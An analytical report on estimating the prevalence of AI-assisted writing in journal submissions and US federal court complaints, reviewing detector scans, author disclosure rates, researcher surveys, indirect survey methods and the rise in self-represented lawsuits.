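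Researchers can test the baseline by pretending that ChatGPT came out earlier. They could fit the trend to 2006–2010, extend it to 2011–2015 and estimate the share of AI-assisted papers in those years, which should be zero. This would answer telescoper's objection, and the catalogue that Saad and Ting used covers the years needed, since it goes back to 1992. For the years after 2022, researchers should report results for several baselines, because the choice of baseline can change the estimate by far more than the statistical error. In astronomy, it moved the 2025 estimate by 26 percentage points, while the statistical interval extended only eight points either way.

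Declared papers can be used to test a method on real assisted writing. A method that works should estimate that nearly all of them are assisted. Researchers who also use declared papers to fit their model, as Saad and Ting did, would need to set some aside for the test. They would have few to spare for the early years, because the astronomy sample contains only 26 from 2023 and 38 from 2024.

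## Journal submissions: publishers' scans, authors' disclosures and surveys

A few publishers and conference organisers have scanned the manuscripts that authors send them. A detector flagged 23% of the abstracts that ten cancer journals received in 2024. By February 2026, more than half of the abstracts submitted to *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. Far fewer authors disclose AI use. Two large medical publishers ask about it at submission, and authors declare it for only 3% to 6% of manuscripts. In surveys, the share of researchers who say they have used AI for their writing ranges from 8% to over 70%.

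### Scans by two publishers

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) scanned manuscripts its journals received from 2021 to 2024. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports the results for 46,500 abstracts and nearly as many methods sections. The detector was Pangram, according to an account in *Nature* relayed by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

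The scan has an unusually good check on false positives, because it included 18,467 manuscripts that arrived between January 2021 and September 2022, before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 40 of their abstracts (0.22%). In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) and 10% of methods sections, so false positives explain almost none of the total. Missed documents are a bigger problem, because detectors overlook much light polishing. If Pangram caught 60% of the assisted abstracts, the true share would be about 38%. Evanko and Di Natale couldn't distinguish text that AI generated from text that it translated or edited. They don't say what score counted as a flag, but it must have been below 0.9 out of 1, since only seven of the 40 flagged early abstracts scored that high.

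Pangram flagged abstracts 2.3 times as often as methods sections. Holzwarth and colleagues found the same ratio by counting marker words in published biomedical papers from 2024. In passages of equal length, they estimated AI use at 32% for abstracts and 14% for methods sections. The agreement is encouraging, but both techniques may be worse at detecting AI help in technical prose.

The share varied widely even within one publisher and one branch of medicine. It was 12% to 15% at three of the AACR's journals and 28% to 33% at two others. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit flagged text. Editors were substantially more likely to reject flagged manuscripts before review, wherever the authors worked. The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, but Price reports that fewer than 25% did, presumably of those whose text Pangram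 flagged.

At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues ran Pangram 3.1 on the abstract of every first submission from January 2021 to February 2026. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human, whether or not the authors worked in an English-speaking country. Of the 4,715 abstracts submitted after ChatGPT's release, 42% scored at least 15%, the editors' threshold for more than minimal AI writing, and 10% scored above 70%. These figures are averages over more than three years, so they understate current use.

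The editors scanned the full text of about 230 manuscripts and found that those with high-scoring abstracts generally had high scores throughout. But some manuscripts with low-scoring abstracts had a lot of AI text in the body, so scanning only abstracts misses some assisted papers.

The editorial also reports what happened to the manuscripts in review. The last column shows those that editors had sent to reviewers but that had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise. Most of these were probably still awaiting a decision.

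| Score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Apparently undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% |

The editors desk-rejected 62% of manuscripts scoring above 30% (736 of 1,190) and 43% of those scoring below it (1,504 of 3,525). The difference is 19 percentage points, not the nearly 30 that they report. The gap approaches 30 points only for manuscripts scoring above 70%.

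The 3.2% in the last row will probably rise a little, because heavily AI-written manuscripts are newer on average and more of them are still awaiting a decision. If editors treat those awaiting a decision as they treated the other reviewed manuscripts in each band, the share invited to revise will be about 5% in the top band and 13% in the lowest.

The editorial links AI writing to desk rejection but does not show that one causes the other. Its statistical model associates a move from the lowest to the highest AI score with a 27-point rise in desk rejection. The rise shrinks to 19 points once the model accounts for teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries, whose papers the editors reject more often anyway. When the editors compared manuscripts by the same author, the rise was no longer statistically significant. Authors who rely heavily on AI may simply submit weaker papers,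 or too few authors may have submitted both high-scoring and low-scoring manuscripts for the comparison to detect an effect.

The journal has published little of this writing so far. The vast majority of its published abstracts score below 15%. The delay between submission and publication must be part of the reason. The editors don't report how many authors disclosed AI use.

### Scans by conferences

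Computer science conferences have published more recent scans, which show large increases. For comparison with position papers, the NeurIPS chairs scanned samples of 996 submissions each from the 2025 and 2026 datasets and evaluations tracks. The share of papers in which Pangram flagged at least half of the text rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in those samples. Among position papers, it rose from 28.5% to 70.5%, despite a new rule that people had to do most of the writing.

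The chairs rejected 178 position papers (18.4%) for breaking the rule and asked for proof that people had done the substantive writing in another 123. Saha and colleagues had found that Pangram labelled about 3% of merely polished peer reviews as AI-written. A review usually fits in one of Pangram's windows, but a paper fills many, so if the errors were independent, a polished paper would almost never have half its windows flagged. Saha and colleagues caution that errors within one paper may not be independent.

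Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content*, scanned all 801 submissions to an ICML workshop on how neural networks work internally. More than 90% of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated, and the rejected papers contained the most AI writing. The organisers had desk-rejected 59 submissions, but only after a person had checked each one for an incomprehensible abstract or fabricated references.

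A larger analysis suggests that selection mainly affects the papers with the highest detector scores. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, compares the scores of conference abstracts with whether the papers were accepted. The acceptance rate was roughly flat across the lowest nine tenths of scores and dropped in the highest tenth. This fits the results from *Organization Science*, where manuscripts in the 15–30% band did no worse than those with less AI writing.

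The penalty could weaken if reviewers also use models to write their reviews. At the ICML workshop, 24 heavily AI-written papers had at least one review that Pangram classified as AI-written and at least one that it classified as human-written. Scores in the reviews classified as AI-written were 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but estimating the AI-written share of submissions from the share of published papers requires an assumption about how reviewers treat AI text, and that treatment may be changing.

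### Publishers' rules and authors' declarations

Most leading journals now ask authors to declare AI use. In January 2025, He and Bu collected the rules of 5,114 journals. They found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no rule they could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Few published papers declare AI use. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found declarations in 76, or 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. About two thirds of the declarations came from journals with a rule on AI use, but those journals also published a similar share of the papers, so the rules don't seem to have increased declarations much.

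Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of using AI has a declaration saying so. He and Bu described the result similarly, but they had not identified any suspected papers. They divided the estimated proportion of AI content in abstracts, which must have been about 17%, by the proportion of papers with a declaration, 0.43%. If half of all papers had some AI assistance, the ratio of assisted papers to papers with a declaration would be more than 100 to one.

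He and Bu's larger analysis covers the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. AI content grew fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that publish mostly open-access papers, and in non-English-speaking countries, especially China. It grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a rule on AI use. This is weak evidence for the claim in their title, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, because they didn't know when each journal had adopted its rule. A journal that adopted one in December 2024 is counted as having had it since 2021. Nearly all the rules also permit AI writing as long as authors disclose it, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce it.

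Authors declare AI use more often when a submission form asks them directly. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, studied the 13 JAMA Network journals, which have required authors to answer questions about AI use since 2023. In the final count, authors declared AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted between August 2023 and October 2025, according to a news item reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found declarations in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts at 49 BMJ Group journals. The group had made disclosure compulsory in April 2024.

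Published papers from the same group of journals contain far fewer disclosures. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, examined 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. Only 15 (0.2%) acknowledged a language model's help with the writing. The period starts before ChatGPT's release, and the search would have missed a statement that mentioned "an AI tool" without naming one. Even so, a researcher who looks for disclosures only in published papers probably misses most of those that authors made to the journal.

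Even the disclosure rates from submission forms are far below any plausible estimate of use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of biomedical papers published in 2024 were AI-assisted. If the same share of manuscripts submitted to the BMJ Group that year were AI-assisted, authors declared AI use in about one in nine of the assisted manuscripts.

Dishonesty is only one possible reason authors don't disclose AI use. The rules differ, and some are hard to apply. The STM Association would exempt language refinement altogether. JAMA's rule covers AI help with creating or revising content but excludes basic grammar and spelling checkers, according to a guide by the company Manusights. An author who asks ChatGPT to correct a paragraph's grammar could reasonably read that rule as requiring disclosure or as not requiring it. Other publishers only encourage openness, including IOP Publishing,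 according to *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) in its own magazine, Physics World. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* suggests that authors may disagree about which uses they need to disclose. The person filling in the form may also not know whether co-authors used AI in their sections.

Fear of the consequences probably also discourages disclosure. He and Bu suggest that authors worry about stricter scrutiny and damage to their reputation, and RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that some have kept quiet for fear of biased editorial reviews. When Arditi and his colleagues asked authors for permission to show their high-scoring abstracts as examples, nearly all refused.

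### What declarations are good for

Authors declared AI use in 5.7% of submissions to the BMJ Group. Hardly any authors have a reason to claim AI help they didn't have, so the true share was at least that high, but the declaration rate can't be used to estimate how much higher.

A rising rate of declared AI use is also hard to interpret, because declarations alone can't show whether more authors used AI or more of those who used it admitted it. HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review* reports that declarations at the JAMA Network journals rose from 1.6% of manuscripts in 2023 to 4.2% in 2025. If 8% of authors who used AI admitted it in both years, use rose from 20% to about 53%. If use stayed at 50%, the share of users who admitted it rose from about 3% to 8%.

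Declared papers are more useful as test cases. They are real manuscripts that authors wrote with AI, and laboratory samples of machine-edited abstracts can't fully imitate them. Wolfrath and colleagues ran the detector OriginalityAI on the articles they studied. By March 2025 it was flagging 11.3% as more than 10% AI-written, but it flagged only six of the 15 declared papers. Taken at face value, that 40% sensitivity would raise the estimated prevalence from 11.3% to 28%. Wolfrath and colleagues declined to make this correction, which was sensible because with only 15 papers the sensitivity could be anywhere from 16% to 68%, and the prevalence anywhere from 17% to 69%.

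Publishers have far larger sets of manuscripts with declared AI use. The BMJ Group's 5.7% amounts to about 1,400 manuscripts and the JAMA Network's 3.3% to about 3,500. Scanning them would show how often a detector catches declared use. As in astronomy, declared and undeclared papers may differ, so the detector might catch undeclared use more or less often. The estimate would still be much better than one based on 15 papers.

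Declarations can also help editors enforce a rule. The NeurIPS chairs normally rejected a position paper outright only if Pangram flagged at least 90% of it, or 80% if there was other evidence against the authors. The threshold was 50% for authors who had denied using AI or said nothing about it. Twenty-two papers came under this lower threshold. Most journals give authors no comparable reason to be candid about using AI.

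### Surveys of researchers

Admitting AI use is less risky in an anonymous survey, so the shares who admit it are higher, but they vary greatly. The table draws on Holzwarth and colleagues' compilation of surveys.

| Date | People surveyed | Use they were asked about | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 2,165 authors listed in PubMed | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
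| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers (Semantic Scholar) | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers (Semantic Scholar) | Drafting paragraphs from ideas | 21% |
| January–March 2024 | 2,021 researchers (Scopus) | Proofreading drafts | 17% |
| March–April 2024 | 1,043 researchers (Wiley) | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers (*Nature*) | Editing their paper | 28% |
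| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers (*Nature*) | Writing the first draft | 8% |
| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Revision and editing | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields (Wiley) | Writing assistance, such as copyediting or translation | Over 70% |

*Nature* published its survey in May 2025, but Holzwarth and colleagues date the answers to a year earlier. If their date is right, the survey is too old to provide a figure for 2025. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded, since the same respondents were three and a half times as likely to have used AI to edit a paper as to write a first draft. In the Semantic Scholar survey, the share was 50% for rephrasing and 21% for drafting.

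Wording may also account for much of the apparent jump in Wiley's results. In 2024, Wiley asked separate questions about translation (40%) and about proofreading and editing (38%), which the 2025 survey combined into one. The combined share in 2024 could have been anywhere from 40%, if everyone who said yes to the second question also said yes to the first, to 78%, if no one said yes to both. The 2025 figure, which 王 gives as 71%, falls within that range, so it doesn't by itself prove that use grew. Other evidence makes growth very likely, but these two surveys can't show how large it was.

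Surveys disagree even when they asked about similar tasks in the same months. In early 2024, the share of respondents who said they used AI for proofreading, editing or rephrasing ranged from 17% to 50%. The surveys drew on different sources of respondents, and people choose whether to answer. If 40% of researchers use AI for writing, and 10% of users but only 5% of non-users answer a survey about AI, the survey will put the share of users at 57%. If people who dislike AI are more likely to answer, the survey will underestimate use. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, because the additional respondents are self-selected too.

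Surveys also count people instead of papers, so they can overstate or understate the share of papers that are AI-assisted. Someone who has used a chatbot on one paper in ten can truthfully report having used it to edit a paper. But if 30% of researchers use AI on everything they write and teams of five form at random, 83% of papers will have at least one such author.

The stigma around AI writing lowers the use people report in surveys by an unknown amount. Library Learning Space (2025) quotes *Nature*'s summary of its survey, which found that academics generally accept the use of chatbots to prepare manuscripts, but relatively few report doing so, and those who do often haven't disclosed it. Some people who don't disclose their use presumably deny it in surveys too. Holzwarth and colleagues think surveys understate use for this reason and because they ask about specific tasks and miss others.

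### Asking indirectly

Survey researchers have long used indirect questions to study tax evasion and drug use, and the same methods would work for AI writing. One of them is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each person rolls a die in private. Those who roll a one answer "yes" and those who roll a six answer "no", whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. A "yes" therefore incriminates nobody, because the person may have rolled a one.

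If π is the share of people who used AI, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π

and therefore

π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 60% of people answer "yes", the estimate is 65%. The calculation is the same as the detector correction, with a false-positive rate of one sixth and a sensitivity of five sixths, except that the die fixes both error rates in advance. The added randomness widens the margin of error to about 4.6 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents, compared with 3.0 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully.

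A list experiment is easier to explain to respondents. Half of them, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I wrote part of this paper while travelling", and report only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I used a chatbot to write or edit part of this paper". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, about 60% of the second group used a chatbot. This method is even less precise, with a margin of error of about 12 points for 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers.

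Neither method helps with self-selection, or with authors who don't know what their colleagues did. Some people also ignore the die and answer "no" to be safe. The methods may improve modestly on a direct anonymous question about light editing, which most academics already consider acceptable. They should help more with drafting, where the 8% in *Nature*'s survey looks suspiciously low.

### How to design a better study

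The journals in the existing scans and the people in the surveys all volunteered. A good study would draw a random sample of manuscripts from many publishers, scan them on arrival, ask the authors whether and how they used AI, and follow each manuscript to a decision.

The precision of an estimate depends more on the number of journals sampled than on the number of manuscripts from each. The AACR's journals, all in one field, differed by 20 points. If the share varies between journals with a standard deviation of 8 points, 500 manuscripts from each of ten journals give a margin of error of about 5 points. The same 5,000 manuscripts spread over 100 journals give a margin of about 2 points.

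Submission platforms are the obvious place to draw the sample, since one platform serves many journals. *Is Growth Always Good News* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals on the ScholarOne platform received 33% more submissions in early 2026 than a year before. The study should therefore take a fixed fraction of submissions throughout the year, because a fixed number from each journal would under-represent the fastest-growing ones.

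A count of AI-drafted submissions should also identify resubmissions, because authors usually send a rejected manuscript to another journal. Suppose a model drafted 200 of 1,000 papers. If authors send those 200 to an average of three journals each and the other 800 to an average of 1.5, drafted papers make up 20% of the papers but 33% of the submissions. The share of submissions is useful for describing editors' workload, and the share of papers for describing what scientists write.

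The scan should cover full texts as well as abstracts. Gartenberg and colleagues estimated that scanning the nearly 20,000 files behind their submissions and reviews would cost an extra $10,000, or about 50 cents each. At that rate, scanning 5,000 manuscripts would cost about $2,500. Getting the files is harder than paying for the scans, since their system doesn't allow automated downloads. Each journal should also supply submissions from before November 2022 to measure false positives, and keep new submissions so that researchers can rescan them when detectors improve.

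Every author, not just the one who submits, should get a short questionnaire about the manuscript, with separate questions on grammar, translation, rephrasing and drafting. An independent body could hold the code that links answers to scans, so editors never see who reported what. Linking answers to scans would show how often the detector flags each kind of use that authors report. It might also make authors less candid, so one random part of the sample should answer without any link and another should answer an indirect question. If the three groups report similar levels of use, the linked answers are probably reliable.

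Editors should not see the scores while they decide. At NeurIPS the scores led directly to rejections, so the outcomes for those papers can't show how reviewers would have judged them. Researchers should wait until nearly every manuscript has a decision, to avoid undecided cases like those at *Organization Science*, and then scan the accepted versions as well. Comparing the first and final versions of the same papers would show how much AI writing authors add during revision and how much editors filter out.

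## Complaints filed in US federal courts

Federal complaints are public, so researchers can measure AI use in them without a court's cooperation. Two studies have done so. Shah and Levy ran Pangram on complaints of all kinds, and it flagged 18% of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers only people who sued without a lawyer. It estimates that between ChatGPT's release and September 2025, an average of 13.9% of the complaints they wrote without using a court's form showed signs of AI. Both figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

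### The Pangram scan

Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. For each, they picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document on the docket, which is nearly always the complaint. They kept it if its description included "complaint" or "petition" and the file contained at least 500 characters of text. After removing the header that the court's system adds, they ran the whole document through Pangram and counted any probability of AI text above zero as a hit.

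| Complaints from | Flagged | Share | 95% interval | Prevalence at 98% sensitivity | Prevalence at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0–0.7% | – | – |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% | 10.6% | 17.3% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% | 18.3% | 29.9% |

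The last two columns correct for the detector's errors, using the 0.1% from 2019–2022 as the false-positive rate. Pangram caught about 98% of peer reviews that a model had written in full, so the 98% column applies if litigants mostly have AI write their complaints. The 60% column applies to a mixture of drafting and editing. If litigants only had AI polish their wording, Pangram might catch a quarter of the assisted complaints, as it did with polished peer reviews, and the prevalence in early 2026 would be about 72%. That is an extreme case, because laypeople who ask a chatbot for help with a lawsuit probably want help with more than the wording.

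Sampling error widens the range further. With only 200 complaints from 2026, the flagged share could be from 13% to 24%, which at 60% sensitivity means a prevalence of 22% to 40%. The upward trend is much more certain than the level in any one year, but the rise of 7.5 percentage points from 2025 to early 2026 still has a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

Even a false positive rate of 0.7%, the top of its interval, would lower the corrected figure for 2026 by only half a percentage point at 98% sensitivity.

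### Whose complaints are in the archive

The 18% figure covers plaintiffs with and without lawyers, but several accounts have applied it only to those without lawyers. Georgetown Law describes all 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes the sample correctly but presents the results as evidence that a growing percentage of self-represented filings look AI-generated.

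Lawyers probably filed most of the complaints in the sample. Shah and Levy took them from RECAP, an archive that depends on a browser extension to upload the PACER documents its users open. Those users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so the archive has few cases without lawyers. Shah and Levy say this made it difficult to repeat the scan on complaints from self-represented plaintiffs alone.

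They conclude that 18% is a lower bound if self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do. The effect of the archive's bias depends on the share of sampled complaints those litigants filed, which the published results don't show. Suppose they filed 8% of the sampled complaints but 20% of all federal complaints. If Pangram flagged half of theirs, it must have flagged about 15% of the lawyers' complaints to reach 18% overall. Weighting each group by its share of all federal complaints would raise the total to 22%. If Pangram flagged every self-represented complaint in the sample, the weighted total would be 29%, and it must still have flagged 11% of the lawyers' complaints. Under these assumptions, self-represented litigants can't account for all of the AI text in the sample.

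The archive could also be unrepresentative of lawyers' cases. People open documents in cases that interest them, and the firms in those cases may use AI more or less than other firms. Shah and Levy don't address this when they argue for a lower bound. The 500-character rule may also have excluded some handwritten complaints, if the scans contained no readable text. Most of those would have come from people who used neither a lawyer nor AI, so excluding them would raise the flagged share slightly.

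Shah and Levy considered whether the archive might contain too many self-represented complaints in recent years, which could happen if chatbots encouraged people to upload their complaints or install the extension. They tried several popular AI tools and couldn't get any of them to encourage either.

### Complaints by people without lawyers

Cohen-Sasson used the same archive but kept only complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, which left 12,842 from fiscal years 2018 to 2025. All are either civil rights cases or what the courts call "other statutory" cases, which are suits under assorted federal laws. Self-representation had grown most in these two categories, so AI use may be higher in these complaints than in those of self-represented plaintiffs generally.

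Cohen-Sasson scores each complaint on three features that earlier research had associated with AI text, rather than using a commercial detector. The features are sentences of similar length, a high density of marker words, and a varied vocabulary. The study measures variety by averaging the share of distinct words within a short window as the window moves through the text, which avoids penalising long documents.

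Cohen-Sasson ranks each complaint from 0 to 1 on three features, with 1 the most typical of AI, and flags those whose ranks add up to more than 2.25, an average above 0.75. Some complaints written without AI are flagged too. If the three ranks were unrelated, about 7% of complaints would be flagged by chance. So Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share flagged before ChatGPT's release from the share flagged afterwards. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for freely written complaints, 4.3 for those on court forms, and 9.8 for both together.

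The smaller rise among complaints filed on forms is consistent with AI being the cause, because a form supplies much of the wording and leaves less room for a chatbot's prose. The forms also give a rough estimate of how much other changes in writing could have contributed. If those changes caused the entire 4.3-point rise among form complaints and affected freely written complaints equally, 9.6 points of the rise in freely written complaints would be attributable to AI. The true amount is probably higher, since people can also paste AI text into a form.

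Cohen-Sasson ran four checks on the score:

- The flagged share rose in step with ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI", with rank correlations of about 0.94. This is weak support, because any two series that climb steadily over 11 or 12 quarters will correlate strongly.
- All three features moved in the expected direction. Sentence-length variation fell by 5.8%, marker words rose by 5.8% and vocabulary became 1.0% more varied. These are small changes, as one would expect if most complaints had not changed at all.
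- The features increasingly appeared together. The share of complaints in the top quarter on all three rose from 2.1% to 8.3%. Before ChatGPT, that was 1.3 times what unrelated features would produce. Afterwards, it was 2.6 times.
- The rise didn't depend on the exact threshold. It was 15.4 points with a looser one (2.00) and 10.3 with a stricter one (2.50).

The third check is the most convincing. A gradual change in legal style could explain why marker words became more common, but it is less likely to explain why the same complaints also have more uniform sentence lengths and a more varied vocabulary.

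None of the checks measures how many AI-assisted complaints the score misses. Some will fall below the threshold, so the 13.9-point rise is best read as a lower bound on the share of complaints that are AI-assisted, as long as the flagged share would otherwise have stayed level. If 7% of unaided complaints and 50% of assisted ones exceed the threshold, a 13.9-point rise implies that 13.9 / (50 − 7), or 32%, of complaints are AI-assisted. The score could easily miss more than half of assisted complaints, because style measures are poor at detecting edited text, and Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that it will miss translation, light editing and legal research done with AI.

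The average also hides growth. Pangram flagged 5% of the complaints Shah and Levy studied from 2023 to 2025, but 10.5% of those from 2025 alone. If the rise in freely written complaints followed a similar path, it would have reached roughly 25 to 30 percentage points by 2025. This is only a rough guess, because the two studies measured different plaintiffs with different methods.

### How the flagged complaints fared

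Freely written complaints that the score flagged did somewhat worse in court than unflagged ones. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Of the flagged complaints, 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a judgment and 8.4% of the unflagged ones, but the 6.4% is three wins out of 47, so the difference means little.

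The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI makes complaints read more professionally without improving the underlying claim, and that easy drafting and an agreeable chatbot encourage people to file weak cases.

Timing could explain part of the gap in dismissals. AI use was growing, so the flagged cases are probably newer on average, and the new cases that have already ended are disproportionately those that a judge dismissed quickly. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending. Shah and Levy reduced this problem by comparing the outcomes of self-represented cases within 180 days of filing. They found little change after ChatGPT's release. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% of resolved cases, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and wins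 stayed below 1%. But their figures include every self-represented case, so a modest disadvantage among the AI-assisted ones might not show.

### The rise in self-represented cases

Many more people now sue without a lawyer. Self-represented parties accounted for an average of 23,210 federal civil cases a year from fiscal 2005 to 2022, according to Shah and Levy. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of civil filings stayed around 11% until 2023, then reached 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. A second official database shows a similar rise, from about 14% before ChatGPT to nearly 20% in 2025.

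Cohen-Sasson found that the share of cases with self-represented plaintiffs had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and rose by 3.0 points a year afterwards. There was no clear jump at the release itself, which is consistent with a technology that spread gradually. The rise was largest in cases where a plaintiff mostly needs to write a convincing account of events, such as civil rights cases, where it was 7.4 points, compared with 0.1 in intellectual property cases.

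AI can bring people to court, as in the District of Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked a judge to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online, including a Reddit post by someone who had Microsoft Copilot write the petition and then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it. Vermont is too small to explain the national increase, since leaving it out lowers the 2024 share by only half a percentage point.

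We can't estimate the prevalence of AI-assisted complaints from the rise in filings. There were about 18,280 more self-represented cases in 2025 than in an average year before ChatGPT, equal to 7% of all civil filings. Prevalence would be 7% if all of these additional complaints, and no others, were written with AI. But it could be higher, because people who would have sued anyway can also use AI, or lower, because some of the additional plaintiffs may have written their complaints without it.

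### Other explanations for the rise

Georgetown Law argues that Shah and Levy ignored causes that had brought people to court without lawyers long before chatbots. Household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their debts can't afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law also reads Shah and Levy's data as showing that self-represented filings grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts made the same argument to Law360 Pulse but put the increase at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, using figures from the courts' administrative office.

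Hardship probably contributed to the growth in self-represented cases, but poorer plaintiffs weren't its main source. Georgetown Law argues partly that people who fall behind on debts get sued. That would produce more self-represented defendants, yet their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in 2025, while cases with self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Poorer plaintiffs can ask the court to waive its filing fee, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Because there were so many more cases, the number with waivers must still have grown by roughly 30%, so more poor people did sue.

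Georgetown Law also points out that the types of cases that grew most involve different people from the types that didn't. People suing over patents or securities fraud can usually afford a lawyer, unlike most people fighting a foreclosure. This is a good objection to treating the pattern across case types as proof of AI's influence, because financial hardship would produce a similar pattern.

The other proposed cause is that the federal government cut back on enforcing the law. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People those agencies might have helped may have sued on their own. This could explain part of the large increase in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen three points in fiscal 2024, which ended four months before the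 new administration took office.

Immigration cases make the more recent numbers harder to interpret. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the district's chief magistrate judge expects civil filings to double in 2026 and attributes the increase to a wave of petitions from immigration detainees as well as to AI-assisted lawsuits. Shah and Levy's list of case types includes such petitions, and detainees without lawyers filed more than half of them even before ChatGPT. Any extension of the series into 2026 should count these petitions separately.

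All these objections concern why more people are suing. Shah and Levy say they haven't identified a causal effect, although they find the increase hard to explain without AI. Tashea thinks nobody has yet shown whether AI produces lawsuits that wouldn't otherwise exist. This question hardly matters for counting AI-assisted complaints, because debt and weak enforcement can bring people to court but don't make the text of a complaint look like a chatbot's.

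### The objections to the detector

Georgetown Law's objections to Pangram apply directly to the count. They include the lack of legal text in Pangram's benchmark and the risk to people writing in a second language. Georgetown Law also argues that detectors miss paraphrased AI text.

Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. These were real complaints from the same archive, and Shah and Levy processed them in the same way, so the result removes much of the concern that Pangram mistakes ordinary legal boilerplate for AI-generated text.

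The test is much less reassuring about complaints from self-represented plaintiffs. If they filed 8% of those 800 complaints, the test included only 64 of theirs. Even if none of the 64 were flagged, the false-positive rate for this group could be as high as about 5%. That error would add less than half a percentage point to the 18%, because the group is such a small part of the sample, but it would matter far more in a scan of self-represented complaints alone.

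The people who sue without a lawyer may also have changed. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of unflagged ones. If more of these new plaintiffs write English as a second language, testing a detector on old complaints can't show how often it would wrongly flag theirs. But such people have more reason to use AI. Law360 Pulse describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who approached about 80 lawyers and organisations without finding one to take his family's discrimination claims against four universities. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, so it would be correct to flag them. Zhong calls AI "a game changer" for people like him who speak English as a second language.

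The old complaints can't show how often detectors miss AI-written text, because none of them involved a chatbot. Newer research on state courts suggests that such misses are the larger problem. Stanford researchers collected filings that were almost certainly written with AI help, because judges had found invented citations in them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed to detect the AI in these filings automatically or needed extensive tuning. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

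Shah and Levy counted any positive probability, which is a very loose threshold. It didn't inflate their figures, because they applied the same rule to every year and it flagged almost nothing before 2023. The rule is more likely to have missed AI-assisted complaints than to have wrongly flagged others.

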